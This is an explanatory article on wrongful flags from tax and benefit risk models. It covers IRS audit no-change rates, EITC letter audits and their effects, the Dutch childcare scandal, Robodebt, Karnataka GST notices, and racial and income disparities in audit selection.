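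Some flags that appear false were probably right, because an audit that finds nothing may have missed something. Even thorough random audits miss things, and ordinary audits examine fewer items.

Conversely, a flag can appear to have been right when the taxpayer does not reply, because the IRS can record the case as a change even though nobody has checked the claim. In fiscal year 2022, 41.6% of audits by letter ended without a response, and the IRS assessed the tax by default in 20.4%, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2023). The taxpayer agreed with the result in only 20.8%.

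These taxpayers rarely appear in the statistics on disputes either. Taxpayers disputed 65% of the extra tax recommended in field audits in fiscal year 2025, but only about 1% of the extra tax recommended in audits by letter. Audits by letter had the lowest agreement rate of any type of audit in 2022, so the small number of formal disputes is better explained by taxpayers not responding than by taxpayers agreeing.

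### How many audits change nothing

The no-change rate is the usual stand-in for the share of wrong flags. The IRS does not publish it separately for letter and field audits, but some groups of returns approximate that split because they are audited mostly by one method. In fiscal year 2025, the IRS conducted about 99% of audits based on the Earned Income Tax Credit by letter and about 99% of corporate audits in the field. It also used field audits for 91% of the individuals with incomes of $10 million or more whose audits closed that year.

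The table covers returns for tax year 2021 and the audits of them that had closed by the end of September 2025. The last column shows how low the rate would be if every audit that was still open led to a change.

| Returns | Audits closed | No-change rate | Rate if all open audits end in a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All individuals | 498,386 | 13.2% | 12.9% |
| Individuals audited over the Earned Income Tax Credit | 223,959 | 18.8% | 18.8% |
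| Individuals with income of $10 million or more | 2,680 | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| Corporations, except S corporations | 4,929 | 37.1% | 29.3% |
| Partnerships | 3,845 | 88.6% | 64.9% |

S corporations, which the table leaves out of the corporate row, generally pass their profits to shareholders for tax purposes.

The no-change rate for partnerships needs careful interpretation. The IRS counts an audit that makes no adjustment to tax liability as no-change, and most partnerships owe no income tax themselves because their profits pass through to the partners. But this definition alone does not explain the rate, which was about 40% for tax year 2015. Audits that find nothing also tend to close sooner, which raises the rate while difficult cases remain open. Even so, at least 65% of the partnership audits opened so far for 2021 will end without a change.

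The Taxpayer Advocate Service suggested that two IRS divisions were not choosing the right returns or issues for field audits, because many of those audits ended in no change in 2018. Audits by letter look better targeted, but this is partly because unanswered audits lower their no-change rate. If 41.6% of the audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit went unanswered, as in audits by letter generally, then about 32% of those with a reply ended in no change. This is a rough calculation, since the no-response and no-change rates cover different groups of audits. It narrows the gap with corporations considerably, and the real difference may be small.

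No-change rates also depend on more than the model. Staff discard some flagged returns before an audit, examiners choose what to check, and many audits begin for reasons other than a risk score. A no-change rate of 13% for individuals therefore does not mean that 87% of AI flags were right. To measure how often the flags are right, the IRS would have to report results by selection method, but TIGTA found in its 2025 review of the newer models that the IRS often cannot do this.

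Former officials expect AI to improve the figures. Sahadi's *What are your chances of being audited* quotes Danny Werfel, a former IRS commissioner, comparing AI to night-vision goggles that help the agency pick the right returns. The national totals do not yet show an improvement. The no-change rate for individuals rose from 9.3% for tax year 2015 to 13.2% for 2021, while the number of closed audits fell from about 873,000 to 498,000. With fewer audits to do, the agency should have been able to drop its weakest cases first, which would lower the rate. But the mix of audits also changed, so the rise is not evidence that the models made selection worse.

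### What happens when an authority screens every return

The Israel Tax Authority plans to use AI to review every report that taxpayers file, up from about 4% today. Its director, Shay Aharonovich, announced the plan in June 2026, according to Ynet's *Tax Authority to use AI to review all tax reports, chief says*. Neither that article nor CTech's *Israel to scan every tax return with AI after finding $7 billion* gives an expected error rate.

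The effect on false flags depends partly on how the authority chooses the 4% of returns it screens. Suppose it screens 40,000 at random from the earlier example of 1,000,000 returns, using the looser threshold. The model produces 560 true flags and 1,176 false ones, a precision of 32%. Screening every return multiplies both numbers by 25 and leaves precision unchanged.

An authority is more likely to screen the returns it already has reason to suspect. Suppose one in five of the 40,000 contains a serious error. The model then produces 5,600 true flags and 960 false ones, so its precision is 85%. The other 960,000 returns contain only 12,000 serious errors, and screening them too adds 8,400 true flags and 28,440 false ones. The total number of true flags is now two and a half times what it was, and the number of false flags is about thirty times what it was. Precision falls to 32%, although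 the model hasn't changed. The IRS saw a milder version of this when it widened its identity-theft filters.

The authority can avoid this outcome by screening every return but pursuing only the highest scores. This is practical because running a model over a million returns costs far less than auditing them. With the stricter threshold from the first example, the authority would get 6,000 true flags and 1,960 false ones. That is 7,960 flags to check, compared with 6,560 when it screened 4%, and they would include serious errors by taxpayers who were not previously screened. However, it would wrongly flag about twice as many people as before.

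The early results from Israel do not show which outcome is more likely. Aharonovich said that the authority had compared capital declarations, in which people list what they own and owe, with other data and found gaps of 20 billion shekels, or about $7 billion. Some of that may be hidden income, but an inheritance, a gift or valuations from different dates could also produce a gap. He did not say how much of the total was unpaid tax.

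## What happens to people who are wrongly flagged?

A wrong flag does little harm if an official spots the mistake before the agency contacts the taxpayer. Once the agency makes contact, the harm depends on how much money it withholds, how hard it is to prove that the return was correct, and what the agency does if the taxpayer doesn't reply. The most detailed evidence comes from the IRS's letter audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC).

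### From a held refund to a lost credit

Suppose a grandmother raising her grandson lives on $15,000 a year and correctly claims a $4,000 credit. The IRS's birth records cannot confirm her claim, and the system flags her return.

Suppose the IRS wrongly flags a woman's claim to the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) for a grandson who lives with her. *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) describes what happens next. The IRS typically writes to her four to eight weeks after she files to say that it is auditing her return and holding her refund, and that she has 30 days to respond. She must show that the boy is her grandson and lives with her, for which she might send birth certificates and school records. She can phone for help, but the IRS does not assign her case to one examiner, so each call may reach someone new.

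The Taxpayer Advocate Service tells people who receive this letter that selection doesn't automatically mean something is wrong with their return, but the IRS holds the refund for the credits it is questioning until the audit is complete. In the returns that Guyton and colleagues studied, the average credit was about $4,200 for self-employed people, or 29% of the income they reported, and $3,500 for wage earners, or 21%. For people this poor, a delay of several months can mean late rent or a loan, even if the IRS eventually pays in full.

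The taxpayer also spends time finding records and may pay someone to help. The agency's costs are better documented. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, cite an average cost of $564 for an audit by letter and $6,418 for one done face to face. Neither figure includes the taxpayer's hours or an accountant's fee. An audit by letter saves the agency money partly because the taxpayer has to work out what to send and explain it in writing.

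If the grandmother's documents aren't enough, the IRS asks for more. If it still isn't satisfied, it sends her a report proposing to deny the credit. She can sign it, object and send more evidence, or do nothing. If she does nothing, the IRS sends a notice of deficiency.

If a taxpayer never replies, the IRS sends several notices over about six months and then refuses the whole credit. In this assessment by default, the agency settles the tax because the taxpayer has not proved the claim, and nobody has to find out where the boy lives. The result is the same if the letters never arrive, although the IRS first searches its data for a newer address and may allow extra time.

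To claim the credit again in a later year, she must file an additional form stating that she is eligible. Some tax software cannot send that form electronically, so she may have to file on paper. The IRS can also ban people from claiming the credit for two years if it finds that they recklessly disregarded the rules, and for ten years in more serious cases.

A survey that Beer, Erard and colleagues cite may help explain why so many audits by letter go unanswered. Among people the IRS was known to have audited, most of those audited face to face acknowledged the audit, while most of those audited by letter said they had not had one. Someone who does not recognise a letter as an audit may not realise what will happen if she ignores it.

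### What happened after half a million audits

Guyton and colleagues, a team mostly from the IRS, tried to measure how these audits affect people's later claims. Simply comparing audited and unaudited claimants would be misleading because the IRS audits riskier returns. The team instead used changes in the number of returns coming in during the filing season, which are part of why the IRS audits some returns but not others with similar risk scores.

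The study compared audited and unaudited returns from 2008 to 2015 that claimed the EITC and had a risk score, using only those filed by single people and heads of household. It excluded returns with no close match in the other group, including the riskiest ones, which the IRS almost always audited. This left about 510,000 audited returns and 980,000 unaudited ones. The study then weighted the returns so that the two groups matched on income, past claims, apparent rule violations and other characteristics.

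The table shows how the audits ended.

| Outcome | Self-employed | Wage earners |
|---|---|---|
| Letter undelivered, credit refused | 10.6% | 10.8% |
| No reply, credit refused | 43.2% | 41.7% |
| Some reply, credit refused without the taxpayer's agreement | 24.0% | 22.0% |
| Credit refused, taxpayer agreed | 14.2% | 16.1% |
| Credit allowed in part | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Credit allowed in full | 7.5% | 8.9% |

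The IRS denied the entire credit in more than 90% of cases, but in over half of all cases it did so because the letter did not arrive or the taxpayer did not answer. The clearest false positives are the people whose credit it allowed in full, about a third of those whose audits ended in either a full allowance or a signed agreement. That proportion may not hold for people who never replied, since those with valid claims had more reason to send documents.

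There is also evidence that many of the flagged claims were wrong. Earlier IRS research found that between 43% and 50% of all EITC claimants claimed too much, and the flagged returns were among the riskiest 6%. The wage earners reported average wages of about $16,800, but employers had reported only about $4,000 for them. Some of the gap could be genuine cash wages, which are hard to document, but the gap is still a much better reason for suspicion than a missing reply.

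A year after the audit, about 65% of the unaudited group claimed the credit, and the audited group was about 30 percentage points less likely to claim it. Audited people also became less likely to file a return at all, by 22 points among the self-employed and 15 points among wage earners. Over seven years, their refunds fell by an average of about $5,200 for the self-employed and $7,000 for wage earners.

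Some of this money still reached the audited person's children, because other taxpayers became more likely to claim them after the audit. Counting claims by anyone for the same child reduces the fall in EITC claims from about 30 percentage points to about 19 or 20.

These averages mix eligible and ineligible people. An audit has worked as intended if someone who was never entitled to the credit stops claiming it, but if the grandmother stops claiming, she loses money that Congress meant her to have. Guyton and colleagues could not tell the two groups apart in most cases, though some of their results are relevant to people with valid claims.

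In the most direct comparison, people whose credit the IRS allowed were less likely to claim it a year later. Compared with the unaudited group, their rate of claiming had fallen by 9 points among the self-employed and 7 among wage earners. This suggests that an audit can discourage eligible people from claiming even when they win. But the result depends heavily on which audits are included. In the wider set, which included riskier returns, the rate fell by only 2 points among the self-employed and rose by 5 among wage earners. The team calls these comparisons "naive" because people who win an audit may differ in other ways from those who lose one.

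Claims also fell among people whose letters never arrived. In the main sample, they fell by 31 points among the self-employed and 28 among wage earners, almost as much as among people who received letters and did not answer. Guyton and colleagues suggest that losing the refund was enough to change their behaviour, whether or not they learned of the audit. Alternatively, many of them may have moved, and a move may also change who lives with a child.

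The IRS writes to some people who appear to qualify for the credit but have not claimed it. The team reports, without giving figures, that audited wage earners became more likely to receive such a letter. This suggests that some people stopped claiming money they were entitled to, although few taxpayers meet the conditions for receiving the letter.

The audits also seem to have discouraged the wrong people. Taxpayers with the highest predicted chance of an audit were more likely to keep claiming after an audit than those with a lower chance. If the predictions reflect real risk, the people most likely to be making false claims changed their behaviour least.

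### Taxpayers whose audits found nothing

Business owners usually have more at stake than a single credit, and their later returns offer another way to look for harm. *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?* (Beer, Kasper and colleagues, 2019) followed 2,453 self-employed Americans whose 2007 returns the IRS had audited and 6,922 whose returns it had not. The study excluded anyone who claimed the EITC, so its findings concern a different population from the one Guyton and colleagues studied.

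Researchers matched each audited person with unaudited people who had similar DIF scores, taxable income and business profitability before the audit, then compared how reported income changed in the two groups. They did the matching separately for people who owed more tax after the audit and people who did not.

People whose audits found extra tax reported about 64% more taxable income the next year than their matched counterparts, and about 44% more after three years. Those whose audits found no extra tax reported about 15% less after one year and 21% less after three. The 15% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about 1% to 30%.

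As Beer, Kasper and colleagues point out, their no-change group includes evaders whom the examiner failed to catch, so the study cannot show that wrongly flagged people start to cheat. An evader whom an audit missed may conclude that the IRS cannot find his cash income and hide more of it. Laboratory experiments have also found that people sometimes cheat more after an audit because they think another one is unlikely to follow soon.

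An honest taxpayer might report less for other reasons. She may have felt insulted and become less careful to report everything, which fits research on trust between taxpayers and tax authorities. She may also have learned from her accountant about a deduction she had been missing, or earned less because the audit took up her time. The study cannot separate these explanations.

Whatever the reason, taxpayers reported less income after audits that found nothing, so a wrong flag may also cost the state tax revenue. An agency that counts only the staff time spent on these audits would miss that loss.

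The same four researchers later examined whether the type of audit makes a difference. Their 2025 article covers about 380,000 self-employed taxpayers, of whom almost 14,000 had their 2014 return audited by letter and over 3,000 had it audited face to face. When a face-to-face audit began before the next return was due, reported tax rose by an average of 42% over the following two years. When an audit by letter began that early, reported tax fell by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second. Audits by letter that began later raised reported tax by 26% in the first year.

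Beer and colleagues could not explain why timing mattered so much for audits by letter. They did not split the results by whether the audit found an error, so the small fall may have little to do with wrong flags. But about half of all audits by letter begin early, so these audits, which are the cheapest kind, may bring in less than their immediate results suggest.

### When officials treat an output as proof

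Three cases outside the United States show the damage at a larger scale. The Dutch and Australian cases concern benefits, not tax, and the Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, used a crude formula instead of machine learning. In the Indian case, officials compared payment totals with a fixed threshold. All three cases show what happens when officials treat an output as proof, but they do not show how accurate audit models are.

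### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration also pays benefits, including help with rent and childcare. About 583,000 households received childcare benefit, according to a 2020 investigation by the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office ran a risk model every month before it paid out. In a 2022 letter to parliament, the junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën) explained how the model worked.

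The model used many indicators to score new applications and changes to existing ones. The office sent those with the highest scores to staff for review and postponed payment until the review was done. Staff could ask for documents and then decided whether the person qualified. The model never made that decision, so a rule that no AI output may be the sole basis for a decision would not obviously have prevented what followed.

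Part of the problem was how strictly staff applied the law. Until the end of 2019, they could stop childcare benefit and demand it back if some information was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of her own share of the cost. If a parent received €10,000 in benefit but paid only €900 of her €1,000 share, an official could reclaim the full €10,000 because of the missing €100. The model may have been right that her file contained an error, but the penalty was far out of proportion to it.

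The risk scores, built to select applications for checks, were also used more widely than the government had told parliament. In December 2021 the government said that the benefits office had not used the model in its fraud investigations. Four months later, the junior minister corrected this. A screening team that assessed signs of abuse had received the scores and could pass them to fraud investigators. The office had also used them to choose addresses for joint inspections and in work related to terrorist financing.

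The tax administration kept a separate register of suspected fraud, called FSV, which became known as the blacklist. It listed people on suspicions that officials had not always confirmed. The finance ministry later acknowledged that the register violated data protection rules and the principles of proper administration.

The number of people the model itself harmed is hard to determine. Between 2014 and 2019, staff reviewed about 79,000 people whom the model had selected. Some received rent benefit rather than childcare benefit, and some reviews presumably ended well. The wider scandal, in which the office wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments, affected tens of thousands of families. As of April 2022, the government had not compared the people the model had selected with those who had applied for compensation, and it could not rule out that selection had increased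 a person's chance of disproportionate harm.

In July 2020 the data protection authority concluded that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën reported to parliament that the authority also found this use unnecessary, because the benefits office had less intrusive options. The office permanently stopped using the model that month, and in 2021 the authority decided to fine the finance minister.

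In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee of inquiry found that the treatment of parents had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned the following month.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the financial regulator APRA's summary of the official inquiry, the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging". The department spread a person's annual income from tax office data evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits.

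Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income for that period. The formula would average his annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, attributing A$13,000 to the months when he earned nothing. The department would then wrongly conclude that he owed money.

The tax office figure in this example is correct. The error comes from using an annual total to draw conclusions about individual fortnights. To challenge the debt, the man would need payslips or bank records showing when he had worked. For the earliest years of the scheme, those records could be more than five years old.

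The department issued debt notices on this basis, and debt collectors contacted some of the recipients. The inquiry heard about their fear and distress, according to The New Daily (2023). Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving notices.

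Counts of the victims vary because they measure different things. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reports that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The New Daily reports that the government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement the Prime Minister of Australia issued when the inquiry reported, refers to more than 500,000 victims.

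The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and a tribunal rejected the use of averaging in many individual cases. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Despite these warnings, the government continued until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year.

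Because the announcement said "solely", a debt could have survived if the department had added even a little other evidence to the averaged figure. In 2020 the government went further when it settled a class action. According to the summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it decided to cancel every debt that it had raised "in whole or part" through averaging. By including debts based only partly on averaging, the government recognised that other evidence does not make an unreliable figure reliable.

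The Royal Commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In her preface (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes described averaging without other evidence as a "patently unreliable methodology", but she was more surprised by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

### The Karnataka notices

In July 2025, small traders in the Indian state of Karnataka began receiving notices about the goods and services tax (GST). The state's commercial taxes department had obtained data on payments made through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets customers pay shops and street stalls by phone. According to Taxo.online's *GST notice* (2025), the data came from two payment companies, PhonePe and Paytm, and covered 2021–22 to January 2025.

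The department used a simple fixed rule, looking for unregistered traders whose yearly UPI receipts exceeded the GST registration thresholds of 4 million rupees for goods and 2 million for services. This rule would catch a shop that was hiding taxable sales, but a payment record does not show what the payer bought, or whether they bought anything.

Shankargouda Hadimani, who runs a small vegetable stall in the town of Haveri, became the best-known case. The News Minute reports that he received a notice for 2.9 million rupees in GST after taking more than 16.3 million rupees through UPI over four years. He said the money came from sales of fruit and vegetables, which are exempt. He had filed income tax returns but, because of what he sold, had not registered for GST.

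The demand was about 18% of everything he had received, which suggests the department treated all of it as taxable sales. His receipts averaged about 4.1 million rupees a year, slightly above the threshold, so a small number of personal transfers could have pushed a trader like him over it. *GST notice row Won't pursue cases 2-3 years old assures CM* (The Week, 2025) reports traders' concerns that many of the notices counted loans and personal transactions.

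Officials described the notices as requests for information. Studycafe's *Commercial Taxes Dept. Sends GST Notices to 7,000 Unregistered Small Vendors* reports that, according to a senior officer, the department could not verify whether the goods were exempt, so vendors should send proof. It also says the department had not raised any tax demands. That is hard to reconcile with the sum in Hadimani's notice, unless the department regarded the figure as a proposal it had yet to confirm. A street vendor who receives a bill for several years' income may not distinguish a proposal from a demand.

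Another official defended the notices, saying that traders should know the tax laws and that "ignorance cannot be an excuse", according to The Week's *GST notices based on UPI transaction Traders on warpath* (2025). Sajjanraj Mehta, a trade activist, accepted that the department was entitled to use the data, but complained that it had given traders no warning and said it should have separated exempt goods from taxable ones before sending notices. Payment data alone would not have shown which goods were exempt, but visiting the stall or asking the trader what they sold might have.

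Nobody has established how many of the notices were wrong, and reports differ on how many were sent. Studycafe gives about 7,000, Taxo.online's *Using UPI data, government cracks down on un-registered traders* (2025) about 14,000, and Taxo.online's *CM Siddaramaiah to meet with trade bodies, officials to resolve GST mess* (2025) over 16,000. Some recipients probably did owe tax, since the data would also pick up shops whose sales of taxable goods were well above the threshold.

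Traders' groups planned a protest for 25 July. On 23 July, Chief Minister Siddaramaiah met them and the state announced that it would not pursue cases going back two to three years, although it maintained that the notices were lawful. The groups called off the protest. According to The Week, the concession depended on the age of a case, so it did not settle which traders had owed the tax.

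## Do wrong flags fall more on some taxpayers?

A model that makes few mistakes overall can still make most of them in one group. Two studies using confidential IRS records examined how audits are distributed by race and income. They mainly measured whom the IRS audits rather than whom it wrongly flags. A group with more errors on its returns will face more audits even if the model treats correct returns the same way in every group.

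### Audit rates by race

The Dutch benefits model used nationality directly, but the IRS does not record taxpayers' race or use it to choose audits. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) therefore had to estimate race before comparing audit rates in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. They studied about 148 million returns for tax year 2014, the 780,000 ordinary audits of those returns, and nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. The paper appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

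For each return, the researchers calculated the probability that the taxpayer was Black from her first name, surname and neighbourhood. If 12% of the population is Black, the starting odds are 12 to 88. If her surname is three times as common among Black people as among others, her first name twice as common, and her neighbourhood five times as common, the odds rise thirtyfold to about 4 to 1, or a probability of about 80%.

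The calculation treats the three clues as independent within each racial group, which the team accepts is probably untrue. It also gives most people a probability of being Black that is between 0 and 1. The team turned these probabilities into audit rates in two ways. The first counts the woman above as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one, so the Black audit rate is Σbᵢyᵢ / Σbᵢ, where bᵢ is the probability that taxpayer i is Black and yᵢ is 1 if the IRS audited that taxpayer and 0 if not. The second fits a straight line to audit rates across all the probabilities and uses its values at 0 and 1 as the non-Black and Black audit rates.

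If certain conditions hold, the first method understates the gap and the second overstates it, so the true gap lies between the two estimates. The team tested these conditions by matching taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. The conditions held for taxpayers as a whole and for people claiming the EITC, but the evidence was weaker for those who didn't claim it. Based on the race voters stated, the gap in audit rates was 0.84 percentage points, or 1.28 after weighting the sample to resemble the country. Both figures fall within the national range of 0.81 to 1.34 points.

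| Share audited, tax year 2014 | Black taxpayers | Other taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| All taxpayers | 1.24–1.71% | 0.36–0.43% |
| EITC claimants | 2.99–3.73% | 0.85–1.04% |
| Taxpayers not claiming the EITC | 0.40–0.47% | 0.29–0.30% |

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Nearly all the gap came from audits by letter. It was widest among unmarried men with dependants who claimed the EITC. In that group, the audit rate for Black taxpayers was more than four percentage points higher. The team found similar gaps in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

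Black taxpayers claim the EITC about twice as often as others, and the IRS audits claimants heavily, but this explains only part of the gap. In the team's preferred breakdown, differences among claimants account for 70% to 73% of it. Other reasonable breakdowns give 32% to 83%.

### What the IRS was looking for

Black claimants underreport more tax on average, but this does not fully explain their higher audit rate, because the IRS also audited them more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts. Elzayn and colleagues used random audits, whose results they already knew, to simulate different ways of choosing whom to audit. Each simulation audited 1.45% of EITC claimants, roughly the actual rate. Some simulations ranked returns by the true error, which no agency could know in advance, and others ranked them by a random forest's prediction of that error.

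| How the audits are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 2.99% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest total underreporting, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest total underreporting, known | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reverses when the target changes from overclaimed refundable credits to all unpaid tax. Refundable credits often depend on children, and random audits disallowed a dependant living with the taxpayer on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. Differences in family structure probably contribute, because marriage rates are lower among Black Americans and an unmarried man who helps support his partner's child generally cannot claim that child.

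The largest total errors come from business owners who hide so much income that they appear poor enough for the EITC, and these people are disproportionately not Black. An audit that finds this hidden income can recover far more than one that looks only at credits, which can recover at most the credit itself. Returns chosen by predicted total underreporting had an average error of $10,164, compared with $5,952 for those chosen by predicted credit overclaims. About one in ten returns in each set had no underreporting, so choosing by total underreporting would not have wasted more audits.

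The target explains only part of the gap. The gap would have been 1.08 percentage points with perfect knowledge of who overclaimed credits, but it was 1.75 with a realistic prediction, close to the actual 1.95. The model's data may be part of the reason. In the birth records that the IRS uses, the father's Social Security number was missing for about 54% of Black claimants' returns and 37% of others'. The mother's was missing about equally often for both groups. A Black father with a valid claim is therefore less likely to have a record that confirms it.

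Elzayn and colleagues also retrained their credit model without six inputs that were strongly linked to race. The retrained model detected a similar amount of underreporting, and the racial gap shrank substantially. This shows that a smaller gap need not mean a worse model. However, their model only approximates the confidential IRS one, so the result does not show that the IRS could drop the same inputs.

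### Equal audit rates and equal false positive rates

None of these audit rates directly measures how often the IRS flags correct returns. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 taxpayers. In group A, 3,000 returns contain a serious error, and in group B, 1,000 do. With the same threshold for everyone, a model flags 20% of the faulty returns and 2% of the correct ones in each group. The tax authority then sets a separate threshold for each group so that it audits 500 people from each.

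| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Same threshold:** true flags | 600 | 200 |
| False flags | 140 | 180 |
| Audit rate | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| False positive rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| **Separate thresholds:** true flags | 425 | 250 |
| False flags | 75 | 250 |
| Audit rate | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 2.8% |

At first, an honest person faces the same risk of a wrongful audit in either group, although the authority audits group A almost twice as often as group B. After the change, the authority audits both groups at the same rate, but an honest person in group B is more than twice as likely to face a wrongful audit as one in group A.

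The conflict follows from arithmetic. If b is a group's base rate, c its catch rate and f its false positive rate, then:

audit rate = cb + f(1 − b) = f + b(c − f)

If two groups have the same c and f, their audit rates can be equal only if their base rates are equal or the flags are no better than chance (c = f). An authority can make both audit rates and false positive rates equal, but only by catching a smaller share of the faulty returns in the group where they are more common. That is hard to defend to honest taxpayers, and it lets more tax go unpaid.

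Figures from Elzayn and colleagues let us apply this to a real IRS risk measure, the Dependent Database, which marks returns on which a claimed child is likely to be ineligible. They compared those marks with the results of random audits. Among claimants with no such error, the IRS was more likely to mark Black taxpayers than others, at about 5% compared with 3%. Among claimants with such an error, it marked 24% of Black taxpayers and 16% of others. A mark is only one part of the selection process and does not always lead to an audit.

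The base rates also differed, at about 29% for Black claimants and 19% for others. In total, the IRS marked about 11% of Black claimants and 6% of others. Under the formula, it would have marked about 7% of Black claimants if they had faced the same catch and false positive rates as everyone else. Most of the gap therefore comes from how the system sorts returns within each group, and only a small part directly from the higher base rate.

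Yet the flags on Black claimants' returns were also more likely to be correct. The published shares imply a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of nearly two-thirds for Black claimants and about half for others, although rounding makes both figures approximate. This can happen without any bias in the score, because a group with more high-risk returns will usually have more correct flags and more wrong ones above a common threshold. Judged by precision alone, the system could seem to favour Black taxpayers, even though an honest Black father is more likely to be flagged than other honest fathers. The false positive rate is the better measure of the harm to people who did nothing wrong.

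### How the choice of model moves audits between income groups

In 2014 the IRS audited people with the lowest incomes at a higher rate than any other group except those earning nearly $1 million. Random audits suggested different priorities, since the share of returns with errors rose with income and the largest average errors were among the highest earners. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) studied whether better models would correct this mismatch.

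The researchers used about 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014, training models on three-quarters of them and testing on the rest. They ranked taxpayers with each model and simulated auditing the top 0.644%, equivalent to about 1.1 million people nationwide. One set of models predicted the chance that a return understated tax by more than $200, and another predicted the size of the understatement. The first model in the table resembles the IRS's discriminant function. Gradient boosting builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

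| Model | What it predicts | Tax found a year | No-change rate | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Chance of an error | $6.07bn | 12.8% | $0.21bn |
| Random forest | Chance of an error | $3.05bn | 3.5% | $0.08bn |
| Gradient boosting | Chance of an error | $4.05bn | 4.2% | $0.08bn |
| Random forest | Size of the error | $10.22bn | 23.3% | $0.50bn |
| Gradient boosting | Size of the error | $10.20bn | 20.0% | $0.50bn |

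The random forest that predicted the chance of an error was very accurate, but it selected nobody in the top fifth of incomes for audit. Errors by lower- and middle-income taxpayers are often easier to predict with confidence, so this kind of model ranks them highly even when little money is involved. The older, less accurate linear method selected high earners more often, and the resulting audits found twice as much tax.

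Predicting the size of the error shifted audits toward people with higher incomes and more than tripled the tax found by the random forest. The number of audits that found no significant error would also rise, from roughly 39,000 to 262,000 out of about 1.1 million. The wrongly flagged taxpayers would mainly be people with higher incomes, who can more easily afford an accountant, but an authority would have to justify nearly seven times as many pointless audits.

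Black and colleagues also tried adding standard fairness rules when training the random forest that predicted the chance of an error. Requiring equal audit rates across income groups cut the tax found to $2.75 billion and raised the share of audits that found no significant error to 8.0%. Requiring equal catch rates cut the tax found to $0.69 billion. Requiring equal false positive rates as well cut it to $0.53 billion, and 13.6% of audits found no significant error.

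These rules did not fully achieve even the equality they were meant to impose. The training applied them to the model's predictions for all taxpayers, but the IRS can audit only the few at the top of the ranking, where the balance may be quite different. The team got better results by requiring that audit rates in the final selection never fall as income rises. This reduced the tax found by only about $50 million and raised the no-change rate to 4.0%. But it still found far less tax than predicting the size of errors, which also improved the distribution of audits across incomes more than adding a fairness rule afterwards did.

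The same change does not reliably narrow racial gaps, so an agency cannot assume that a model that is fairer by income is also fairer by race. When Elzayn and colleagues switched from predicting the size of an error to predicting the chance of one, the racial gap grew if the model was used to find all unpaid tax and shrank if it was used to find overclaimed credits.

### Non-compliance, cost and the law

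Black claimants did have more disallowed dependants, which is a fair reason not to treat the whole racial gap in audits as error. But even a search for overclaimed credits with perfect information would have produced only about 55% of the gap among EITC claimants, and a search for the most unpaid tax would have reversed it. Defenders of the existing audits who cite differences in compliance also assume that the IRS should look for credit errors first.

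Cost is a stronger defence. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that examiners' time costs about $23 per EITC audit, or $370 if the taxpayer has substantial business income. These figures exclude overheads, which partly explains why they are much lower than the $564 average given earlier for audits by letter. If the IRS targeted total underreporting without changing the number of audits, the share involving substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the cost would rise nearly tenfold. An agency short of trained examiners could not make that change quickly.

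The extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, even under a less favourable estimate based on the hours that random audits take. The team also ran a version that kept the existing split between business and non-business audits. Targeting total underreporting still narrowed the racial gap in that version, but by less. Cost therefore justifies changing the target gradually, but not keeping it.

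Black and colleagues show that a tight budget can shift audits toward people with low incomes. They gave each model a budget of $125 million and ranked returns by the predicted benefit per dollar spent. Almost all the audits went to people with low incomes, because an audit of someone in the top tenth of incomes could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audit. The simulation probably exaggerates the advantage of cheap audits, since it combines the cost of ordinary audits with the tax found by thorough, line-by-line ones. An audit that consists of a single letter about a child would not find everything that a full audit finds.

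Direct evidence on audit revenue favours auditing high earners. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimated from the agency's accounts and enforcement records that an extra dollar spent on audits brought in more than $12 from taxpayers in the top tenth of incomes and $5 from those in the bottom half.

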